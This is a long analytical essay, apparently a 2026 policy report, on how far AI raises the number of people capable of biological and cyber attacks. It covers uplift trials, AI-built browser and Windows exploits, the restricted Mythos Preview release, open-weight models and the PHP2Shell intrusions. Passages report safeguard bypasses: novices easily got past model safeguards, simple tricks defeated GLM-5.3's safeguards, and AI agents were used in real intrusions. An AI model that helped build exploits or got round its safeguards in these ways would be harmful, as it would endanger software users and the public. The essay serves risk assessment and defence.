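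The largest gap in this evidence is that no past attacker had cheap expert help. In an essay in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan warns that AI may give small groups without expertise, or even individuals, capabilities that once belonged to armed forces and states. Aum and al-Qaeda had money but could not buy enough skill. EternalBlue is the closest precedent, but it helped with only one step, and the people who gained most were already experts. An AI model that could also write the rest of the worm, or talk a novice through laboratory problems, would help people who lack that expertise.

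Past attack rates may be a poor guide to these newcomers. A scientist spends a decade acquiring dangerous skills, watched by colleagues and sometimes security officers, and has a career to lose. Suppose that AI enabled 100,000 more people to release a dangerous pathogen two years before defences were ready. At the rough rate for biologists, the chance of at least one attack in that time would be about 8 per cent, and halving the number of people would lower it by four percentage points. At the rate for worm writers, the chance would be between 63 and 89 per cent, and halving the number would lower it by more than 20 points. The newcomers' rate is probably higher than the biologists', because they have not gone through the same selection, but lower than that of the worm writers, most of whom were not trying to kill anyone.

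## Experiments on how many people AI makes capable

An *uplift trial* compares what people can do with and without an AI model. Volunteers who lack some skill all attempt the same tasks, one group with AI models and the internet, the other with only the internet. *Uplift* is the difference between the two groups' results. For biology, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) asks whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

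As with other tests of AI models, the answer bears on how fast the number of capable actors grows and not on how many of them would attack. The volunteers are mostly students paid by the hour, and none of them is trying to kill anyone. (AI might also help people who were already capable to succeed more often, which would raise the attack rate, but trials with novices do not measure that.)

### Novices in a real laboratory

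By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether such knowledge helps beginners in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which is the largest and longest of its kind.

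Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the way scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

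The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

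The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, who also expected more success than occurred, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

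The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. In that group 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests that AI helped a little and probably did not triple the chance of success.

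The participants' records show that models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description.

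### Novices on written tasks

The effect is much larger in tests done on paper or a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. The study was a joint project of Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With AI, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without it 5 per cent, and experts without it 22 per cent.

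The design was weaker than Active Site's. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating in a fixed order between having AI and not having it. The other 47, who could program, each did the computing problems either with AI or without it. AI also gave no advantage on a long virology design problem in which every participant received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58 per cent on it and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already supplied much of the knowledge that AI would otherwise have found.

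On many of the tests, a model working alone scored higher than a novice using several models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Uplift could therefore rise as people get better at working with AI, even if the models stayed the same. In the AI group, 90 per cent reported no trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Anthropic had earlier run trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, these showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, although some earlier trials of this sort had only eight to ten participants.

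Both large trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference between a fourfold effect on written tasks and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory therefore comes mostly from the tasks, not the models. By December 2026 those models were more than a year behind the best ones, and neither trial can show how much difference newer models would make. For this reason, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

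Active Site's experiment could understate or overstate what a real attacker could do. A real attacker could work for years and study at night, which Active Site's rules forbade. But they would also need materials and an equipped laboratory, which Active Site provided for its participants and an attacker would probably have to obtain in secret.

### Why several hard steps keep the number low

Five of the trial's 76 participants without AI completed the core tasks. At that rate, about 66,000 of a million similar people could do these tasks with the internet alone, and the confidence interval for AI's effect would put the number with AI between 16,000 and 172,000. These people could not necessarily make a weapon. Participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and never had to use the product of one task in the next. The trial did not test obtaining a dangerous pathogen or releasing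 it effectively.

Suppose that an attack takes five steps and that 10 per cent of novices would manage each one. If success at one step is independent of success at the others, only 10 novices in a million can do all five. The effect of AI then depends on how many steps it helps with:

| What AI does | Novices per million who can complete all five steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Makes one step certain to succeed | 100 |
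| Multiplies success at every step by 1.42 | 58 |
| Raises success at every step to 50 per cent | 31,250 |

An AI model could turn every beginner into an expert at one step and still leave only 100 capable people in a million. If it became moderately good at all five steps, the number would jump to tens of thousands. A capability can therefore look safe in repeated trials and then spread very quickly once AI makes the last hard step easier.

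Active Site's results show how one difficult step can limit AI's effect on a whole sequence of tasks. If AI multiplied success at each of the three core tasks by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. The pooled model estimated that AI multiplied that chance by only 1.32. The likely reason is DNA assembly, which was one of the hardest tasks and the only one at which fewer people had succeeded by the end in the AI group than in the group without AI.

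Treating the steps as independent simplifies the calculation but is surely not exactly right. A patient, careful novice does better at every step, so more people would finish than multiplying the success rates suggests. Groups can also divide the work, so each step needs only one member who can do it. Aum Shinrikyo had the money and people to do this and still failed, so having more people does not help if none of them can do the hardest step.

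Novices may also be the wrong people to test. If Montague is right that only well-resourced actors could make a new pathogen with global consequences, the risk of one depends on whether AI helps trained scientists, which neither trial measured. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because these will be much harder to design than trials with novices.

### Exploits that a model builds alone

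Tests of AI hacking often use no volunteers because the model can do the whole task itself. These tests measure the model's success rate and computing cost, which together give the average cost of a success.

Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for security flaws and found 22 in two weeks. It then asked the model to turn the reported flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which together cost about $4,000. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times on the same test and got part of the way in another 29 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, which draws on the assessment by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). These figures count successful attempts, many presumably at the same flaws, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily exploit 181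 different flaws.

None of Opus 4.6's exploits would have worked against an ordinary user, because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections. The most important was the *sandbox*, a sealed compartment in which Firefox runs code from websites. An attacker needs a second exploit to get out of it. Mozilla stresses in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that a sandbox escape is, in turn, useless to someone who has not already broken into the sandbox. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's greatest worry about Mythos Preview was that it could combine such exploits into complete attacks.

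*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, supports this reading. Epoch combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mostly in building exploits. It was less sure that the model had become much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and companies had begun spending far more on searching for them.

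#### Working from published fixes

An attacker does not have to discover a flaw. When a software company publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack the users who have not yet updated. This used to take an expert weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour, while Opus 4.8 managed two and Opus 4.6 one. (They tested the engine by itself, without the rest of the browser.)

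They then tested the models on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, giving them compiled programs but no source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. No other model built any. NSA analysts reportedly spent a year on EternalBlue, which would have cost far more. But this comparison overstates what the model achieved, because EternalBlue broke into computers from outside, while these exploits work only for someone who can already run a program on the machine.

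Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is open-weight. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 using only what was public on the day of each Firefox release, including fixes that Mozilla had put in its source code but not yet sent to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that once told to look for such fixes, the model chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help.

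GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack was a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Each cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours to build. Unlike the engine-only tests, this one covered the complete browser with its normal protections. The model also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past those protections in the most recent versions. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder.

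Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the Epoch AI result is consistent with theirs.

### What a price per exploit means

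In computer security, a low success rate mainly adds expense. Opus 4.6 failed in nearly all its attempts but still produced exploits for about $2,000 each, because trying again costs a few dollars and a computer can check the result at once. An attacker can also practise on a private copy of Firefox without alerting anybody. A laboratory novice with a 5 per cent chance of success over eight weeks can't run the experiment several hundred times. A chain of hard steps is therefore a weaker barrier to hacking than to biology, at least for the steps that a model can rehearse offline.

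The $1,000 per attack leaves out what Ament and colleagues spent beforehand. Their research on Firefox cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over the six attacks, that is roughly $17,000 each for someone starting from nothing. Someone who got hold of a finished set-up would have paid $6,000 for all six. The higher figure is a better guide to who could attack first, and the lower one to how many could follow if the tools leaked or someone sold them.

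These exploits also go out of date. The six versions were current for 40 days in total, so keeping a working exploit throughout would have cost about $150 a day, or $4,500 a month for each actor. Ransomware gangs can easily afford that, but it might deter a curious teenager. Prices are likely to fall. The Decoder reports that, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, simpler hacking tasks cost about $15 each with Opus 4.6, $6 with GLM-5.2 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did half a year earlier.

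But defenders can also raise the price. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome browser and failed, though they warn that they might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the pool of capable attackers has expanded "dramatically", since a few thousand dollars can now replace scarce expertise. This is true of the one step they tested, but they note that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. With the Firefox attack, a criminal would have to lure people to the web page, pick out the valuable passwords from the stolen files, and turn them into money without being caught. Even experienced criminals often fail at these later steps. Fewer than half of LockBit's affiliates appeared to have received any money.

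The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could break into weakly secured systems, but had not yet tested it against networks with active monitoring and people responding to intrusions. So the number of people who can obtain a browser exploit has probably grown much faster than the number who can carry out a profitable or destructive attack. A similar gap followed the EternalBlue leak. An AI model that can also help with the remaining steps of an attack would narrow the current gap.

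### One uplift result, several policies

Suppose that 1,000 people could already carry out a catastrophic biological attack without AI, and that defences will be ready in 24 months. Those people account for 24,000 actor-months. Suppose also that AI raises the number of capable people by the factor that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, 1.42, which adds about 10,000 actor-months. (This is generous to the estimate, which concerns single tasks and not whole attacks.) With a first-attacker structure, what AI adds to the risk depends on the attack rate:

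| Attack rate per month | Chance of catastrophe without AI | Chance with AI | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 29% | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 97% | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

At the lowest rate, the rough historical estimate for biologists, someone could reasonably argue for leaving AI models open to researchers and accepting a very small added risk. But if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that added risk amounts to about 34,000 expected deaths, so cheap precautions would still be worthwhile.

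At an attack rate of one in 100,000, the same uplift is a strong reason to keep dangerous help away from novices. The reason would be stronger at the top of the trial's interval, where AI multiplies the number of capable people by 2.62 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 47 per cent. At one in 1,000, restricting AI achieves almost nothing, because the original 1,000 people are enough to cause the catastrophe. Money would be better spent on vaccines, protective equipment and control of materials, which work against all attackers. For a per-actor harm, by contrast, AI adds 42 per cent to the damage at every attack rate, so restricting it becomes more valuable the more often people attack.

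The Firefox result is just as hard to interpret without an attack rate. Suppose 1,000 people can afford GLM-5.3's exploits and manage all the remaining steps. If they attack as rarely as the people who could have written destructive worms around 2000, the first attack should take 90 to 200 years. If they attack as often as LockBit's affiliates, who each prepared nearly two attacks a month, there will be about 1,800 attacks a month.

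Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, so the choice is mostly about how quickly to get fixes to users. Firefox already ships weekly updates, which would be plenty for the first group. For the second group, each day between publishing a fix and delivering it exposes more victims. Mozilla would therefore have good reason to follow Ament and colleagues' advice and keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, even if fewer outsiders could check the code before release.

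## What happened as hacking-capable AI spread in 2026

In April 2026, only about fifty organisations could use an AI model able to build complete attacks on widely used software. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that came close. Both release dates are public and attackers have had a few months to respond, so 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of the first-attacker and per-actor models.

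If the first-attacker model were right and attackers were eager, one enormous attack should have come soon after the first hostile group got hacking-capable AI. If the per-actor model were right, intrusions should have multiplied as more groups got it. Events so far look more like the per-actor model, but this is a weak test because defenders had a head start and the most capable attackers had reasons to hold back.

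### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 unnamed organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. This was a defender-first window in Commey's sense, except that Anthropic did not promise to make the model available to everyone at the end.

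The model was well ahead of its predecessors. Mosk reports that it was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network. The chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model.

However, Anthropic could withhold only its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and sceptics cited by Epoch AI pointed out that it was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Other tests show a wider gap, such as a US government test of exploit building on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts risky hacking requests, and OpenAI gives a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals. So from late April, both Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos Preview and the safeguards on GPT-5.5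 held attackers back, though some attackers might get around the safeguards.

### How quickly open-weight models followed

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the closed model that performs about as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

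AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. It warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

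Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports a test in which GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They described Glasswing as a head start. It had lasted nearly five months, from the announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In October, Barry estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months.

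The next head start could be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models in general ability. The lag in hacking may differ.

Some observers had given up on containment before GLM-5.3 appeared. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious actors. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wanted the discussion to move beyond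 denying attackers access to the best models. Saxe expected criminals to use open-weight models for long-running fraud as well as for finding secret flaws. Fraud doesn't require an exploit, so patching software would do little to stop it.

### What defenders did with the head start

The best evidence on Glasswing comes from Mosk's November 2026 study. Publicly disclosed software flaws normally get an entry in a shared international catalogue. Mosk used these entries to count the flaws that the twelve launch partners and IBM disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared these counts with those of 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing.

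Mosk assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures by the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms would have grown at the same percentage rate, and attributes any difference in growth after the launch to the model. The Glasswing firms had each been disclosing about 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120 per cent, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level.

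Most of these flaws were probably new discoveries. A typical Glasswing firm's own staff went from finding about 4 flaws a month to finding 32. The median time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms weren't just clearing out old reports. When Mosk tested a launch date one year earlier than the real one, the effect disappeared.

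#### What the comparison can identify

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because much of the world depends on their software, so they were not a random sample. The Chinese firms are much smaller and must report flaws to their government within two days. These differences would not matter if they stayed constant, and Mosk finds no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around April.

A harder problem is that American firms could also use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer public models from April and May, while Chinese firms could use neither. Mosk finds that access to earlier American models does not explain the result. But that check cannot separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the effects of models released after it, so the 120 per cent may include some benefit from those later models.

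Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, most of which could presumably buy the same public models. The rise relative to that group is only about 40 per cent, and the estimate is much less certain. The rise is smaller partly because this comparison has to stop in May, before Anthropic admitted more organisations, whereas the effect measured against Chinese firms grew over the summer. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

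Finding flaws protects people only if someone fixes them. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The extra disclosures by Mosk's 13 firms were about 470 a month, or 2,800 over six months. The two figures cover different organisations, but companies were evidently finding flaws faster than they could fix and disclose them. The firms still kept up with flaws that outsiders reported through one large disclosure programme. Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent in fixing these flaws.

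Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. So some of the benefit may have reached firms Anthropic left out, although Mosk notes that part of the shift could be the continuation of an earlier trend.

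#### Why attacks did not fall

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited stayed about the same. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that no attacker had been using. Mosk calls even the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The counts are small enough that attacks on these firms could have risen or fallen moderately without the change showing up in them.

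Nearly all of this also happened before attackers had a comparable open-weight model. Mosk's data on exploitation cover flaws published up to August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Attackers had barely begun to use the model by then, while defenders had already made use of the time before its release.

The extra disclosures could also have helped attackers. The number of the Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but exploitation did not rise with it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, even many more exploits would lead to few extra attacks until attackers automate the rest of their work.

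### Black October

In the second half of October, companies and security researchers announced so many severe flaws within about a week that people began to talk of "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists two flaws in GitLab, a platform where companies store and build their code, along with others in a basic Linux code library and a popular tool for connecting software to AI models. Somebody also accidentally posted details of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

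PHP2Shell caused the most alarm. It is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, that can let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Silcock cites an estimate that it affected more than 70 per cent of the internet. Sceptics replied that AI models often produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic conditions.

Two teams of defenders used the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to find the two flaws and build exploits for them. One team was at the security company Calif, which was working with an OpenAI programme, and the other was at Google's security company Wiz. A 2024 audit had already found one of the flaws, but PHP's developers had set it aside because they couldn't agree on a fix and nobody could see how to exploit it.

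#### A leak and an early patch

PHP's developers had planned to publish the fix on Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday someone revealed on an internet forum that the flaws existed, without saying how they worked. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the developers announced that evening that they would release the fix at 14:00 UTC the next day. According to Silcock, the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit in action, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

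According to Silcock, no attacks had been reported shortly before the fix came out, but attackers were already exploiting the flaws when it was released. Website owners in October therefore had no time to install the fix before attacks began, and some took their servers offline. By comparison, owners of Windows computers had 59 days between Microsoft's patch and the WannaCry attack.

Many servers could not install the fix at all. On 20 October about 884,000 machines on the internet reported running PHP 8.1 or older, 59 per cent of those that reported any version, and PHP's developers no longer repair those versions. (This counts what the machines reported, and not all of them were necessarily vulnerable.)

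#### Who attacked

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the clearest case. The security company Dream found that suspected China-linked hackers had located about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. About 5,000 of these showed which version they were running. The hackers narrowed the list to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and took full control of 25 servers. Dream observed the attack on 25 October, four days after the patch. Three of the servers were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the hackers then stole login details. The firewalls used PHP 8.0, which is too old to receive PHP's own fix.

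The hackers' infrastructure contained Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This is fairly good evidence that the hackers used AI, but it does not show which model built the exploit, and Dream's evidence does not point to GLM-5.3 in particular. It also does not show that the hackers would have failed without AI, since state hackers wrote exploits of this kind long before AI could help.

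A suspected Chinese group had Claude Code installed, even though Anthropic does not offer its services in China. This suggests that restrictions may not stop sophisticated attackers, although the group may have been using Claude Code with another company's model.

Another security company, CYFIRMA, found a suspected North Korean group using 21 hijacked machines to probe 216 servers for the same flaws. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that the group scanned slowly and abandoned a machine at the first sign of blocking. CYFIRMA had only moderate confidence in its attribution.

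In a third case, an intrusion into a European government body, Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell because it could not confirm how they got in. Its researchers said the attackers reached password data within two hours. They also saw signs of an AI agent, such as commands that labelled their output in a form that a program could easily read. The intrusion was real and may have involved an AI agent, but it is not evidence about how attackers used these flaws.

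#### How much damage it did

Nobody seems to have published a credible total for the damage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that incident-response companies were strained. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. If that figure is right, the loss could rival WannaCry's. But Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have always suffered large thefts, so another one is weak evidence about AI's effect.

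The known PHP2Shell attackers were selective, and neither released a worm. The suspected Chinese group found 19,000 firewalls and broke into 25 servers, and the suspected North Korean group tried to stay unnoticed. Their aims may explain this, since spies and thieves both benefit from secrecy, but the exploit may also have been unsuitable for a worm. According to Dream, the suspected Chinese group's version was built specifically for one firewall platform, whose generous memory settings made part of the attack possible. An exploit that needs this much tailoring would not spread through millions of different servers as EternalBlue spread through Windows computers.

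Several groups pursued different victims, which fits the per-actor model better than the first-attacker model. The first PHP2Shell intrusion left targets for other groups and did not provoke a response that stopped the next one. Attacks also began within a day of the leak, which supports the assumption that actors who can exploit a newly public flaw will soon do so.

### A disaster or an acceleration

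In April, several people had predicted something much worse if a model like Mythos Preview escaped. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has collected some of their warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected that attackers would have secret exploits for essentially all software and that chaos would follow. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread.

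Lambert had thought from the start that people were exaggerating the danger. But Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because the risk to computer systems was real and present.

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that the pessimists had made a testable prediction and that the evidence was going against it. Lambert's reason was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared and little seemed to have changed. Lambert also thought that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

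Black October began about two weeks later. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the world maintains software. The chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services, and ordinary infrastructure still worked. Lambert also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

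Lambert's distinction between "acceleration" and "step change" describes how fast harm grows, while the first-attacker and per-actor structures describe whether later attacks add to it. Even per-actor harm can jump overnight if a published model makes thousands of people capable at once, and first-attacker harm can stay at zero for years. So the absence of a sudden jump is stronger evidence against the most frightening forecasts than against either structure.

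#### What three quiet months rule out

Suppose 1,000 groups had been able to use GLM-5.3 to cause a cyber catastrophe since the end of August. That adds up to about 3,000 actor-months by early December. If each group had a monthly attack rate of 0.001, the chance of no catastrophe in that period would be 5 per cent. At a rate of 0.0001 it would be 74 per cent, and at 0.00001 it would be 97 per cent.

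The quiet period is therefore good evidence against a large pool of eager attackers who only needed a model, but weak evidence about anything rarer. The number of groups is also a guess. If only 50 had the skills for the rest of the attack, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of three quiet months, even at the highest of those rates.

PHP2Shell is also less reassuring than it might seem, because NotPetya came 74 days after the EternalBlue leak, and 74 days after the PHP patch is 3 January 2027.

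### Whether the delay explains the mild outcome

Lambert's claim about April does not follow from what happened in September. Wiblin was talking about criminals getting Mythos Preview while the flaws it had found were still unpatched. People began using GLM-5.3 nearly five months later, after some of the world's largest software companies had disclosed thousands of additional flaws. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have begun searching the same code on about the same day. By the estimates Landolt and colleagues used, attackers would then have finished an exploit about three weeks before defenders shipped a patch.

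The autumn could therefore have been mild because the delay worked or because the delay was unnecessary. Both explanations predict few attacks, so the total number of attacks is not evidence for one over the other.

Some evidence suggests that attackers were not short of exploits. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were clearly using AI, for example to improve phishing messages and copy websites, but that attacks on flaws unknown to defenders had not visibly increased. Sanabria guesses that criminals don't need to look for new flaws because they still do so well with ones that are years old. This is plausible, given how slowly organisations deal with known flaws. A criminal who already has more vulnerable targets than they have time to attack gains little from GLM-5.3's ability to find new flaws.

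If this explanation is right, the delay prevented little opportunistic crime in 2026 and would have prevented little even if it had lasted longer. It may still have protected against spies and state hackers, who need an unfixed flaw in a particular target. But they are also the attackers most likely to have found a substitute for the delayed AI.

#### A comparison that could settle it

If the head start protected people, attackers with GLM-5.3 should do better against software that Mythos Preview never searched than against software it did search. The obvious products to check are those of Chinese firms, which were excluded from using Anthropic's model to find the flaws first. People all over the world use these firms' routers, phones and cameras.

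Mosk's data are not yet sufficient to answer this. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published. For Glasswing firms' products, it typically appears the same day. If a flaw in a Chinese product was published when GLM-5.3's weights came out and was then exploited, the first evidence would typically appear around late February 2027. The comparison will always be imperfect, because Chinese firms have been free to use GLM-5.3 for their own defence since August. But if attacks on their products rise sharply in 2027 while attacks on Glasswing firms' products do not, Anthropic's delay will look much more valuable than it does now.

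The same comparison shows a drawback of restricting access by country. Chinese firms make equipment used in networks worldwide, so leaving flaws in it unfixed also exposes their foreign customers. Lambert thinks more broadly that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders, and such models do give excluded firms and volunteer maintainers a strong tool. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but they judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. Ament and colleagues, who used the model to attack Firefox, do not say which side will gain more overall.

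### Time against particular exploits

If Uren and Saxe are right that capable models will reach attackers anyway, withholding one model gives defenders more time only against the exploits that model would have produced. That gain is permanent where users install fixes, because the exploits then stop working. But companies keep writing new code, and stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

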